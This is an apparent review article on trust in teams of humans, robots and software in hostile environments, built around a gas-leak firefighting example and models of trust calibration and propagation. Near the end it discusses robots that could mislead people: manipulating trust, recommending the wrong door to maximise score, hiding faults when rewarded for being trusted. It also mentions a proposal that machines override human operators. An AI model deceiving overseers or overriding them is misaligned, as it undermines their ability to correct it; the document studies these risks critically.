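# Trust in Teams of Humans, Robots and Machines in Hostile Environments: What Users Need to Know to Rely on Them

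## Hybrid teams, hostile environments and the meaning of trust

A hybrid team is any combination of humans, robots and software agents (programs that act on their own within a task) that depend on one another to get something done. Fire services, armies and the operators of nuclear sites want such teams mainly for places where they would rather not send people alone. A robot can enter a gas-filled room first, and a program can merge the reports of several robots faster than a person can. But people's safety then depends partly on machines whose workings they mostly cannot inspect, at moments when they have little time to check. Researchers who work on trust in hybrid teams study how people come to rely on them and what would justify doing so.

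Suppose two firefighters answer a call about a suspected gas leak in an office building. They bring two wheeled robots, each with a camera and a gas sensor, and a tablet program that maps the robots' readings and proposes which rooms to search next. One firefighter goes in behind the robots. The other stays at the entrance with the tablet and the radio, and a commander in the street decides whether anyone goes in. The firefighter inside needs the gas readings, the program needs the robots' locations, and the robots need somebody to open doors. All three people count as users here because each must decide whether to rely on the team.

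### Who belongs to the team

The phrase "hybrid team" owes much to William Lawless of Paine College in Georgia and Donald Sofge of the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Trust and Interdependence in Controlling Multi-Agent Multi-Tasking Autonomous Teams* describes robots, machines and humans "working interchangeably". By 2016 Lawless and Sofge were writing about arbitrary combinations of the three and asking what would let users trust such a team to operate safely in a hostile environment. Their answer draws on a theory of interdependence that borrows from physics. Dependence is a better test of team membership than interchangeability, which is too strict for most real teams because, for example, a small wheeled robot cannot carry an injured colleague downstairs.

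Engineers in Bristol used "hybrid" differently. T-B PHASE was a £4 million research partnership between the University of Bristol and the technology company Thales from 2017 to 2023. In its *Thales-Bristol Partnership in Hybrid Autonomous Systems*, "hybrid" refers to a system's interactions with humans, with the environment and with other autonomous agents. The university counted individual people and whole crowds among the "natural autonomous systems" that engineered ones must work alongside. In this sense, an office worker who comes down the stairs against orders is part of the hybrid system, because the robots have to steer around her and she can ruin the search. She is not a member of the hybrid team, because nobody depends on her to find the leak.

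### Hazards and adversaries

An environment is hostile if it endangers the team, often without anyone intending it. Gas, smoke, radiation and a stairwell that blocks radio are hazards, which are not directed at the team's weak points. An adversary is an opponent who observes the team and chooses conditions or inputs to make it fail. In the office building, the adversary might be someone who opened the valve on purpose and wants the responders to search the wrong wing.

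How far a user can rely on a test result depends on whether the danger is accidental or deliberate. Suppose the fire service tries a robot in a hundred kinds of room and it misses the gas leak in only one, a print shop where solvent fumes overwhelm its sensor. If accidental leaks occur equally often in all hundred kinds, the robot will miss about one leak in a hundred, and the commander can plan for that. But somebody who has learned about the solvent can spill some beside an open valve, and then the robot will miss the leak every time. A user facing only accidental hazards can therefore work with the average failure rate across conditions, provided that the tests resembled real buildings. Such tests are hard to achieve because a fire brings smoke, heat and loss of radio contact together, and a robot that copes with each separately may not cope with all of them. A user facing an adversary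 needs to know the failure rate in the worst condition that the adversary can create.

A robot's operating limits are the stated conditions under which the evidence for its safe behaviour holds, and they depend on whether the threat is a hazard or an adversary. For a hazard, the limits can be physical, such as temperature, smoke density or distance from the transmitter. For an adversary, they must also include assumptions about what the opponent knows, can physically access and can afford. These assumptions are harder to check, and they go out of date.

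An adversary can also compromise a member of the team, whether a robot, a program or a person, by controlling or corrupting its reports or actions. A broken gas sensor's errors are unrelated to what would hurt the firefighters most, but a compromised sensor can give correct readings all morning and then a false one at the door where an error is most dangerous. Its earlier accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the next reading is correct. Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate, the damage may spread by the same routes. University of Bristol's *Research challenges* defines a cascading failure as a local fault, natural or malicious, that grows as it spreads rapidly across connected components.

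### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another human. The firefighter's trust in a robot is her expectation that it will help find the leak, in a situation where it might fail and she could be harmed if it does. Reliance is her resulting behavior, such as delegating the search of a room to the robot or following its all-clear without taking her own reading.

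Trustworthiness is how far the robot actually merits the expectation, whatever anybody believes. Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist who has worked on trust for some thirty years, insists on distinguishing it from trust. In *The Elephant in the Room*, he points out that people can give trust but not trustworthiness, and that they can knowingly trust something untrustworthy.

Some researchers define trust differently. A widely used definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, reserve the word for relations in which both sides have a concept of trust. On their view, a person can have only "confidence" in a machine that lacks one. The distinction has some merit as a point about language,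 but the firefighter at the door faces the same decision whether we call it trust or confidence.

Lee and See distinguished attitude from behaviour because people do not always act on their attitudes. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but whether people act on those intentions depends on circumstances such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time. The firefighter may trust a robot completely and still not use it, because it is two floors up and she is standing next to the valve with a hand-held detector. If the detector then fails, she may send for a robot she thinks is poor, because the alternative is to go in without any readings.

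Something similar happened in an experiment set up much like the office building. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) had 22 people, nearly all of them members of the public, each play a firefighter checking a large room for gas leaks with two small rovers. Experimenters secretly drove the rovers. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes, and those participants reported lower trust afterwards than the others did. Yet they completed nearly as many inspections with the robots, about 4.4 on average against 4.9, and the analysis found no effect of the interruption on that number. This is largely because the rules required a robot at five inspection points, so participants who had lost faith in the machines still needed them to finish the job. With eleven people in each group, the experiment could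 also have missed a modest difference. One participant declined to speak of trust at all, regarding it as a human quality, but said "I do rely on things".

Researchers cannot measure trust in a robot by counting how often people use it, or predict what people will do from a questionnaire about trust.

### Matching trust to what the team merits

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the team's trustworthiness in the current conditions. Over-trust is more trust than the team merits, and under-trust is less. In one of Lee and See's examples of over-trust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In one of their examples of under-trust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

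Trust can be well calibrated on average and still not help a user decide when to rely on a robot. A firefighter might rate her trust in a robot at seven out of ten everywhere, even though it is nearly perfect in corridors and hopeless in stairwells. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability barely change her trust. They also say trust should be specific, so hers should distinguish the robot's camera from its gas sensor, and should drop when the smoke thickens and recover when it clears.

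Whether it is wise to rely on a machine also depends on the alternative. Abbass and colleagues, drawing on experiments by Dzindolet and others, explain that trusting an aid that performs worse than the unaided person leads to misuse, while distrusting one that performs better leads to disuse. A mediocre robot may be worth relying on for a firefighter who has no detector, but not for one who has a good detector.

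The amount of trust a task requires also changes during a mission. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, contrast a slow rover mapping an empty building with an unreliable drone flying near civilians. They propose keeping trust sufficient throughout, either by raising it or by giving a human more control so that the task requires less trust. If the robot does not merit more trust, raising it produces over-trust, and only giving a human more control improves safety. Webb and Hunt account for this by including "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a task may be beyond the robot.

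Trust can match a machine's trustworthiness by luck. A firefighter who trusts a robot because it looks sturdy may happen to have a reliable one, but that trust will not change if the robot becomes less reliable and still looks sturdy. Following a distinction by Jacovi and colleagues, *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) calls trust warranted only when the machine's trustworthiness causes it.

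### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. Performance is what the automation does, such as how reliably this robot has found leaks so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. A firefighter who knows that the robot samples air at ankle height has reason to doubt it when the gas is lighter than air and collects under the ceiling, even if its record is perfect. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. A robot designed to inspect intact pipework may be a bad choice after an explosion. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, and performance is the easiest of the three to observe.

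Several British studies of human-robot teams have adopted a more recent model that divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. The model comes from *What is it like to trust a rock?* (Lewis and Marsh, 2022), which starts from the idea that people already make trust decisions about machines and could use help making better ones. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) turns the three parts into questions about a teammate. Is it the most appropriate one for this task in this situation? Is it acting in a way that fits the team's goals and its circumstances? Is it acting to support the team, within set principles such as the law?

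Researchers define these terms differently. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, treat predictability as the probability of completing a function successfully, which is narrower than fitting the team's goals. They also count availability as part of capability, which is sensible because even an excellent robot cannot help if it is on the wrong floor. The terms in the Lee and See model also do not match those in the Lewis and Marsh model exactly. Lee and See place predictability under performance and integrity mostly under process. In the Lewis and Marsh model, as these groups apply it, integrity also covers whose goals the member is serving, which is closer to Lee and See's category of purpose.

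Many of the participants in Bristol questioned the idea of integrity in a robot, but about a quarter picked it as the most important of the three. One participant at first took the robots' silence, which the experimenters had scripted, for a signal fault, but after three or four unanswered calls started to "wonder whether there was an integrity issue". To avoid guessing about a robot's character, Hunt and colleagues apply integrity to single actions, which are judged by their effect on the team and their compliance with principles. A robot's reputation is then the record of those judgements.

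Neither set of three includes a separate item for adversaries. A robot compromised by an adversary may still be capable and, until the crucial moment, entirely predictable. *IMPACTS*, a trust model that guided the design of a decision aid for military targeting, does include security among the seven characteristics a system needs to gain and keep its human partner's trust (Hou, Ho and Dunwoody, 2021).

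### Five questions for a user

The models describe what goes into trust, but a commander in the street needs something like a checklist of what to find out. The following five questions are this reference's own criteria, not a published standard.

1. *What can each member do, and where do its limits lie?* For the robots this means which gases the sensor detects and at what concentration, whether they can climb stairs, and how long the batteries last. The firefighters have limits too, starting with the air in their breathing sets.

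2. *How does one member's failure affect the others?* If a robot loses track of its position, the program may enter its clean readings under the wrong room. The map then shows an unsearched room as clear, and the program directs the other robot elsewhere.

3. *What does the team do when links or sensors are lost?* A robot that drops out of radio contact in the basement might stop, come back or carry on. The firefighter at the entrance needs to know which, and whether the rooms it was searching stay green on the map. In the Bristol experiment the rovers simply continued their rounds. The tablet warned once of a possible communications problem, and after that it answered each call only with the message that the robot was unavailable.

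4. *How could a user tell that an adversary has compromised a member?* Silence alone settles nothing, since a thick wall and a jammer look the same on the tablet. The firefighters could compare a robot's reading with a hand-held detector. They might also have a runtime monitor, which is software that checks a system's behaviour against stated rules while it operates. It could flag a robot that reports from two floors within a second, but not a plausible lie.

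5. *Who can take over?* Webb and Hunt want a team to settle before the mission when control will pass from robot to human, for instance if a robot must choose between its search and helping a civilian to leave. Naming a person is only the beginning. A NATO research group, according to Nordic Defence Sector, regards meaningful human control as part of a complex socio-technical system and not as a simple attribute. The firefighter at the entrance can take over a robot only if she has a working link, a usable picture of its surroundings, the skill to drive it and enough time.

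### Why answers about the members do not add up

Suppose the commander has good reason to trust each member separately. The robot can detect gas only above a certain concentration, and it correctly reports that it has found none. The program correctly colours the room green, which its manual defines as "no reading above threshold". The firefighter, who is well trained and alert, takes green to mean that she can remove her mask. Testing each member separately would have found nothing wrong. The team failed because the meaning of the reading changed as it passed from one member to the next.

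Joining a team also changes how its members behave. Baber and colleagues describe a person who comes to rely too heavily on automated teammates and pays less attention to details and risks. An assessment of such a firefighter working alone would overstate how carefully she searches with robots. Baber and colleagues conclude that it is the system as a whole that succeeds or fails.

Trust in one particular human or machine (member trust) can therefore differ from trust in the whole team (team trust). Hunt and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that the weakest component limits trust across the system, though they add that a task involving only some of the members needs sufficient trust only among those. That may be a fair guess about how trust behaves, but it would be wrong as a rule about trustworthiness, because a team can be more or less trustworthy than its weakest member. It can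 be more trustworthy when a firefighter with her own detector can catch a robot's mistake. The green room shows that a team can also fail when no member is weak. Two good robots may also share one bad sensor design, so that a single cause disables both (a common-cause failure).

The missing information concerns relations between team members. The Australian Army Research Centre asks how a team's composition, its communication structure and the separate goals of its agents affect the safety of an operation. Inspecting a single robot could not answer that. Writing about human-machine teams in *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance*, Lawless, Sofge and colleagues (2023) cite the physicist Schrödinger's observation that the best possible knowledge of a whole need not include the best possible knowledge of its parts. He was describing quantum entanglement, whereas the firefighters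 have the opposite problem because they know the individual members but not how the team works as a whole.

To justify using this team, a fire service could write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The safety case would include data sheets for the two robots and training certificates for the two firefighters. The service would also have to show what each colour on the map means to the person reading it, how long a room stays green after its robot stops reporting, and which firefighter should notice that the reports have stopped.

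## Theories and mathematical models of trust in a team

A commander could use a theory of how team members affect one another, and Lawless and Sofge have been working on one since at least 2013. Other researchers have worked on narrower tools, namely a formula for how one person's trust in a robot spreads to a colleague and a scheme for keeping trust sufficient during a mission.

### What interdependence theory holds

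Two members of a team are interdependent when what one does changes what the other can usefully do. Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, gives the example of a waitress and a cook, who depend on each other all evening but would describe it differently. He argues that questioning such people one at a time loses the interdependence that makes them a team. It is also impossible to divide the team's result into one share per member.

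Lawless measures interdependence with entropy, which grows with the number of arrangements a system might be in. For n equally likely arrangements it is log n. Suppose each of the two robots in the office building might be in any of four rooms. Each then has an entropy of two bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4), and if they wander independently the pair has four. If one robot always takes the room diagonally opposite the other's, then knowing where one is settles where the other is, and the pair has only two bits. Lawless takes this drop as the mark of a team that fits together:

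S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

A team that fits spends little energy on holding itself together and has more left for its task. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023), in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, turn this into a trade-off modelled on the uncertainty principle in quantum physics:

Δς × ΔM ≈ C

Here ς is the team's structure, M its performance, Δ the uncertainty in each, and C a constant. In the best teams Δς shrinks towards zero and ΔM grows without limit. In the worst, such as a couple going through a bitter divorce, the reverse happens.

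According to the theory, outsiders can control a good team only indirectly, because an order to one member disturbs them all. If the commander in the office building sends one robot upstairs, the program loses half its readings and the firefighter inside loses the machine that was going ahead of her. The commander may do better to choose the members, set the task and its boundaries, and let the team adjust. The theory also implies that the more tightly a group binds its members, the more powerful it becomes and the more likely it is to make a disastrous mistake together. For emergencies, however, Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, proposes letting the machine intervene directly and override a dysfunctional human operator, as it might have done in the Germanwings crash of 2015, which the copilot caused deliberately.

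Lawless and Sofge (2022) accept that game theory works in closed systems but object that real teams work in open ones. Lawless (2022) writes in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems* that game theory needs a context constructed for the players, and machine learning needs a stable one. A team working in a building with a gas leak has neither kind of context. Swarm control lets many drones hold a pattern, each watching its neighbours or following a leader, but the members of a team do different jobs at the same time. The objection to game theory is too broad, since game theorists have studied conflict and hidden information for decades, but it holds where nobody can list the players' options and payoffs in advance.

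The theory predicts that a team works best when it is as small as its task allows, because surplus members get in the way. It also predicts that when the facts are uncertain, a team that argues over alternatives will make better decisions than one that must reach consensus. According to the theory, an opponent can find a team's weak spot by probing until the team's structure becomes disordered or its output falls, and a machine planted to steal from a team should look like the best possible teammate until the theft is complete.

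### The evidence for interdependence theory

None of the four main findings behind the theory comes from a team of humans and robots. In a study for US Air Force educators, the amount of specialised manoeuvre training predicted which pilots of single-seat fighter jets won their engagements, but exam scores on air combat did not. A second study found that oil firms from freer countries had fewer redundant workers. In 2017, for example, Exxon produced about as much oil as Sinopec with roughly an eighth of the employees. A third found that freer nations had smaller militaries and that redundancy correlated with corruption. The fourth linked schooling to patents in the Middle East and North Africa.

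Lawless later reported an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.97) when he compared falls in oil companies' share prices around the shock of March 2020, adjusted for revenue per employee. The sample was five American firms from a front-page chart in the *Wall Street Journal*, so it provides no test of the contrast between free and authoritarian countries.

These are associations between headcounts and national statistics, and many things besides teamwork affect how many people a state oil company employs. They are also little help with the prediction that matters most in a hostile environment. This calculation counts a fire crew's second gas sensor as redundant, just like a company's surplus clerk, but the crew carries that sensor in case the first one fails. A commander cannot use figures about oil firms to decide whether to leave the second robot at the station.

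The evidence on debate comes from case studies. Citizens' boards at two American nuclear sites advised the Department of Energy on cleaning up military waste. The board at Hanford sought consensus, quarrelled, and complained that it could not agree on concrete recommendations. The board at Savannah River voted by majority and pressed for faster work. Savannah River closed its first two tanks of high-level waste in 1997, long before Hanford closed any. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two boards, and their sites differ in many ways besides the boards' voting rules.

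Lawless also applies the theory to past accidents, where it can be made to fit almost any outcome. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, weighed alternatives under uncertainty, as the theory recommends. He explains their error by adding that teams make their worst decisions when emotions are high. That may be true, but the case does not test the theory, because the theory could also have explained a correct decision.

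A more basic weakness of the mathematics is that the inequality above holds for any two things, with equality when they are independent. If the two robots always crowd into the same room instead of taking opposite ones, the pair still has two bits of entropy, even though one robot is now useless. Lawless offers a second inequality for dysfunctional teams, in which the joint entropy is at least as large as either member's own, but with ordinary probabilities this is true of every team. The inequality can fail for entangled particles, although applying that result to teams would require showing that they resemble such particles. The trade-off formula relates uncertainties, but Lawless and colleagues read it as relating amounts of disorder and output. Until somebody measures both quantities in a working team, users cannot calculate from the formula how much a given amount of disorder reduces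 performance.

Outsiders have supported the general idea more than the physics. According to Lawless, Cummings's study of 500 American science teams found that the best were highly interdependent. The US National Academies state that nobody can break a team's performance down into individual performances. Lawless and colleagues count this among the first direct evidence from outsiders, but note that the Academies cite nothing for it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), an independent survey, repeats Lawless's admission that the field lacks a formal mathematical foundation for designing and operating such teams. It also criticises existing studies for fixing the boundaries between human and machine tasks in advance.

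In *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) write that machines are still far from being teammates who both speak and physically react to one another. In *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026), Lawless aims to provide a mathematical physics for any mixture of humans and machines, drawing on three case studies and two field studies. For now, the theory offers users only advice. The best of it, from 2013, is to find out how a team performs under both competition and cooperation before trusting it.

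### How trust passes from one person to another

The trust inference and propagation (TIP) model of Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) quantifies trust in a team of two people and two drones. Each person learns about a drone by using it or by hearing from the teammate who has used it.

Trust is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Because people's ratings fluctuate, the model treats each rating as a draw from a Beta distribution, a spread of probability between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two quantities. One is α, the person's accumulated good experience of the drone, and the other is β, the bad experience. The expected trust is

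trust = α / (α + β)

After a session with the drone, the person's experience grows:

new α = α + s × p

new β = β + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the fraction of the drone's answers that were right, and s and f are the weights this person gives to success and failure. A colleague's report r works through its distance from the person's present trust t. If r is higher, the person gains good experience, and if it is lower, bad experience:

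new α = α + ŝ × w × (r − t), if r is above t

new β = β + f̂ × w × (t − r), if r is below t

The weight w is the person's trust in the colleague, and ŝ and f̂ are the person's sensitivities to good and bad reports.

In this example, a person starts with α = β = 2 and weighs failures twice as heavily as successes (s = 1, f = 2). The drone gets nine answers out of ten right. A colleague whom this person trusts at 0.8 then reports a trust of 0.9. With a sensitivity of 2, the report adds 2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.57), or about 0.53, to α. The last row of the table shows the result if the colleague falsely reports 0.2 instead.

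| Step | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Drone gets 9 of 10 right | 2.90 | 2.20 | 0.57 |
| Colleague then reports 0.9 | 3.43 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| Colleague instead reports 0.2 | 2.90 | 2.79 | 0.51 |

To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search simulated sites for armed figures over 15 sessions. In each session, a participant had three seconds to judge each of ten locations, while a drone highlighted any threat it detected. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the drones were assigned at random. After every session the participants rated the drone they had used, told their partner the rating, and then rated the other drone and each other.

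The model's typical error (root-mean-square, on the scale from 0 to 1) was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored partners' reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. People evidently adjust their trust in a machine based on what a colleague reports, and the model captures much of how they do it, though it could not fit participants whose trust swung back and forth.

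These errors show how closely the model fits existing ratings, not how well it predicts new ones. For each person and drone, the researchers fitted six parameters to sixteen ratings and measured the error on those same ratings. The rival version had only four parameters to fit. After each session, participants also saw on a screen exactly how many answers their drone had got right, an advantage firefighters don't have.

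### When a teammate's report is false

The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully, and the experiment encouraged this by paying a bonus for the pair's joint performance. In the worked example, a single lie removed most of the trust that nine right answers had built. A report has more effect the further it is from what the listener already thinks, so the most extreme lie has the largest effect. The model also takes trust in the colleague from the participants' own ratings and does not lower it when the colleague's reports contradict experience.

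Guo and colleagues prove that trust in a drone settles after many sessions, but not necessarily at the drone's accuracy. For the person in the example, it would approach 0.82 for the 90% drone and 0.43 for the 60% drone. Repeated lies can distort trust in the long run. Suppose this person uses each drone in every other session and hears about it in between from a liar, who always rates the good drone 0.2 and the bad one 1. If trust in the liar stays at 0.8, the equations lead to trust of about 0.54 in the good drone and 0.61 in the bad one, so the person ends up preferring the worse drone despite having used both.

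This can happen even if everyone on the team is honest. An adversary might alter the rating as it passes through the tablet, or a colleague might sincerely report 0.9 for a compromised robot that has behaved perfectly so far, which is how Lawless and his co-authors expect a planted machine to behave. If the same robot has deceived three colleagues, the model counts their reports as three separate pieces of experience.

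In the model, trust also changes more slowly as experience accumulates. After a hundred sessions at 90%, the person in the example has a trust of about 0.81. If the drone then gets everything wrong for a session, trust falls only to 0.79, whereas the same session right after the first would have lowered it from 0.57 to 0.41. This is reasonable if the drone has a stable error rate and has been unlucky, but not if an adversary has just taken control of it. The drones in the experiment kept the same accuracy throughout, so the results do not show whether people's trust would change as slowly as the model predicts.

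### How well such models match known effects

There are several competing models of trust, and the choice among them matters. In *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared four trust models, including one of their own, with a baseline that ignored trust. Both the humans and the search for survivors, hazards and supplies were simulated. Allocating tasks by trust generally helped more in teams of ten humans and ten robots than in teams of two humans and two robots, and no model was best in every case. But the small teams searched flat ground and the large teams searched ground full of obstacles, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of team size from that of terrain.

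Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, compared a simulation's results with effects that a meta-analysis by Hancock and others had established in real people. Four of the eight simulated effects fell within the published margins of error. The effects were also in largely the right order of strength (a rank correlation of 0.83), with the robot's reliability first. This is a modest success, because Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set some of the simulation's parameters.

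The simulation did much worse on the balance between lost and gained trust. Following the meta-analysis, Kalluri made each failure count 1.5 times as much as a success, yet over whole runs the simulated people lost only 0.31 units of trust for every unit they gained. Kalluri attributes this to failures being relatively rare and to the robots repeatedly repairing trust. But in the scenario with unreliable robots, two thirds of tasks failed, so rarity cannot explain the result there. If outcomes alone drove trust in that scenario, losses should have been about three times gains, but they were only about half of gains. Something else in the program was raising trust, most likely the robots' messages to the people near them.

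That scenario also ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100. Kalluri takes this as a warning about over-trust. However, trust in that scenario started at 70, compared with 50 or 20 in the others, and the final order of the scenarios follows their starting values. The result may reflect the program's settings more than human behavior. Such dependence on starting values would still be a serious fault in a model that had to run during a real mission.

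### Trust that is good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt want to use such models during missions, in a loop of measuring, modelling and acting that would keep trust sufficient for the task at hand. They call this "satisficing".

The system would measure trust through indirect signs, because people can't fill in questionnaires during an emergency such as a fire. It would record how often a person delegates to the robot or overrides it, how quickly the person makes decisions, and perhaps how closely the two move in step, which was correlated with changes in trust in the Bristol experiment. A Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, would turn these signs into estimates. In one illustration, a team of five whose members average fewer than 1.5 communication links each counts as sparsely connected, which is evidence of weak cohesion.

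Each robot would keep two models. The "trust-out" model estimates how far the robot can trust each teammate, and the "trust-in" model estimates how far each teammate trusts the robot. The two need different evidence and lead to different actions. If a teammate breaks the rules, trust-out falls and the robot monitors that teammate more closely. If a firefighter keeps overriding the robot, trust-in falls and the robot might apologise or explain itself.

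The loop can also give a human more control. Suppose mapping an empty corridor requires trust of 0.5, entering a gas-filled room ahead of a firefighter requires 0.8, and the robot has earned 0.6. The robot can map the corridor alone, but a person should supervise or drive it when it enters the room. Webb and Hunt think some morally fraught decisions require more trust than any robot can earn, and that a human must make them.

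This is the most practical of the approaches, but it is still an outline. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that the evidence for their measures needs strengthening. A loop that used delegation as a measure of trust would have failed to detect the loss of trust in the Bristol experiment, because the rules kept people using the robots. Jamming would reduce the number of links, which would look like a loss of cohesion, and it would also rule out closer human control as a remedy.

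### Whether a robot could mislead people about itself

A robot that estimates people's trust and acts to change it could deceive them. Apologising, staying close and moving in step may raise trust without making the gas sensor any better. Webb and Hunt cite an experiment in which people's prior information about a chatbot changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it. They intend such "trust priming" to give people an accurate picture of a robot, including where it may fail. But neither the trust-in nor the trust-out model estimates how good the robot is at the task. Without that estimate, the loop cannot distinguish a drop in trust caused by a misunderstanding, which it should repair, from one that reflects a correct judgement.

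A robot could deceive people without anyone intending it to. Obi and colleagues describe an earlier model by Guo and others, called "reverse psychology", in which people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. If the robot predicts this and is designed only to maximize the team's score, its best strategy is to recommend the wrong door. Guo's group proposed a reward that balances performance against gaining trust. This removes one incentive to mislead people but creates another, because a robot rewarded for being trusted benefits from not disclosing its faults.

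An adversary who took over the robot would also gain its trust-in model, including a running estimate of who had begun to suspect something. Webb and Hunt propose reviewing after each mission whether the actions taken brought trust to a sufficient level. A fire service would also need to check whether each action moved trust closer to the level justified by the robot's real record. It could keep that record, and the authority to lower the robot's autonomy, on equipment the robot cannot alter.

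## Laboratory experiments on trusting several machines at once

A robot's performance affects people's trust in it more clearly than anything else experimenters have varied. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled results published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers reported correlations with trust, and eleven compared groups who had met different robots or worked in different conditions. Hancock and colleagues sorted the influences on trust into three categories: the robot, the person and the surroundings, which include the task and the rest of the team.

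| Influence on trust | Correlation (r) | Difference between groups (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Surroundings | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Performance here includes reliability and false alarms, and the other attributes include a robot's personality and how human it looks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, so performance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust. The other measure, d, is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.71 means that a typical person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about three quarters of the other group do.

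The figures for the person are the least informative. The −0.02 comes from only two experiments, one of which found no effect (0.01) and the other a large negative one (−0.88). Hancock and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had studied operators' training, experience or workload, which a fire service can influence. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 extension of the analysis by Hancock's group, found significant influences in all three categories. The earlier analysis probably found no effect of human traits because there were too few studies.

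*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covers 21 studies from 2011 to mid-2020, starting where the 2011 analysis stopped. After removing four extreme results, McKenna and colleagues found that the changes experimenters made raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was largest (0.49) where people had to rely on a robot to complete a task without knowing how competent it was. They conclude that robot performance is the thing to improve. That goes beyond their evidence, because many of the studies in this group varied the robot's gaze or voice, or whether it made remarks that showed vulnerability, rather than its performance. The differences between the groups of studies were also not statistically significant (p = 0.53).

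Most research on trust in machines concerns one person and one machine, as Webb and Hunt point out, and there have been few real experiments with several moving robots. One study in McKenna's collection used three robots that offered answers in a card-matching game. People who knew the robots' preliminary answers showed far more trust than people who did not (a difference of 1.2 standard deviations). A group of robots can therefore sway people, but this result does not show whether people can identify a bad robot among them.

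### One faulty machine among several

Suppose one of the two robots in the office building reports gas where there is none. The firefighter can lower her trust in that robot alone, which psychologists call component-specific trust, or in both, which they call system-wide trust. In the second case, she judges the team as a whole instead of judging each member.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could agree with an aid or ignore it. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability rather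 than judge each aid separately. If they simply averaged the two, a perfect aid would seem 87.5% reliable when paired with one that was right 75% of the time.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and had the faulty aid miss faults instead of raising false alarms. They also dropped the flying task, in case people had treated the aids as one system only because they were too busy to track each one. Distrust still spread to the perfect aids. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were perfect, and people again trusted the perfect aids less. Simple averaging explains this result less well, because the eight aids had an average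 reliability of 96%, which should have left trust in the perfect ones almost intact.

Tunstall and colleagues also compared the effects of false alarms and missed faults. An operator can show trust by acting when an aid raises an alarm (compliance) or by leaving things alone when it is silent (reliance, in a narrower sense than usual). False alarms spread more distrust than misses did on both measures. A fire service may reasonably set the threshold on a robot's gas sensor to allow some false alarms in order to miss fewer leaks, but those false alarms could also make the firefighter slower to act on a true alarm from the other robot.

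The same effect occurs with drones as with gauges. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had people supervise four simulated drones whose software labelled targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone was inaccurate, participants checked the software's labels more often, spent longer on the images and made more mistakes. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although these were right every time. If each drone sends the same number of images, checking all four takes four times as long as checking only the faulty one, and three quarters of that time is spent on images with no labelling errors.

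Making the machines look different does not seem to stop distrust from spreading between them. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe an experiment by Kluck and others in which half the participants had four similar drones and the other half had drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups, and it showed in participants' behaviour as well as their ratings.

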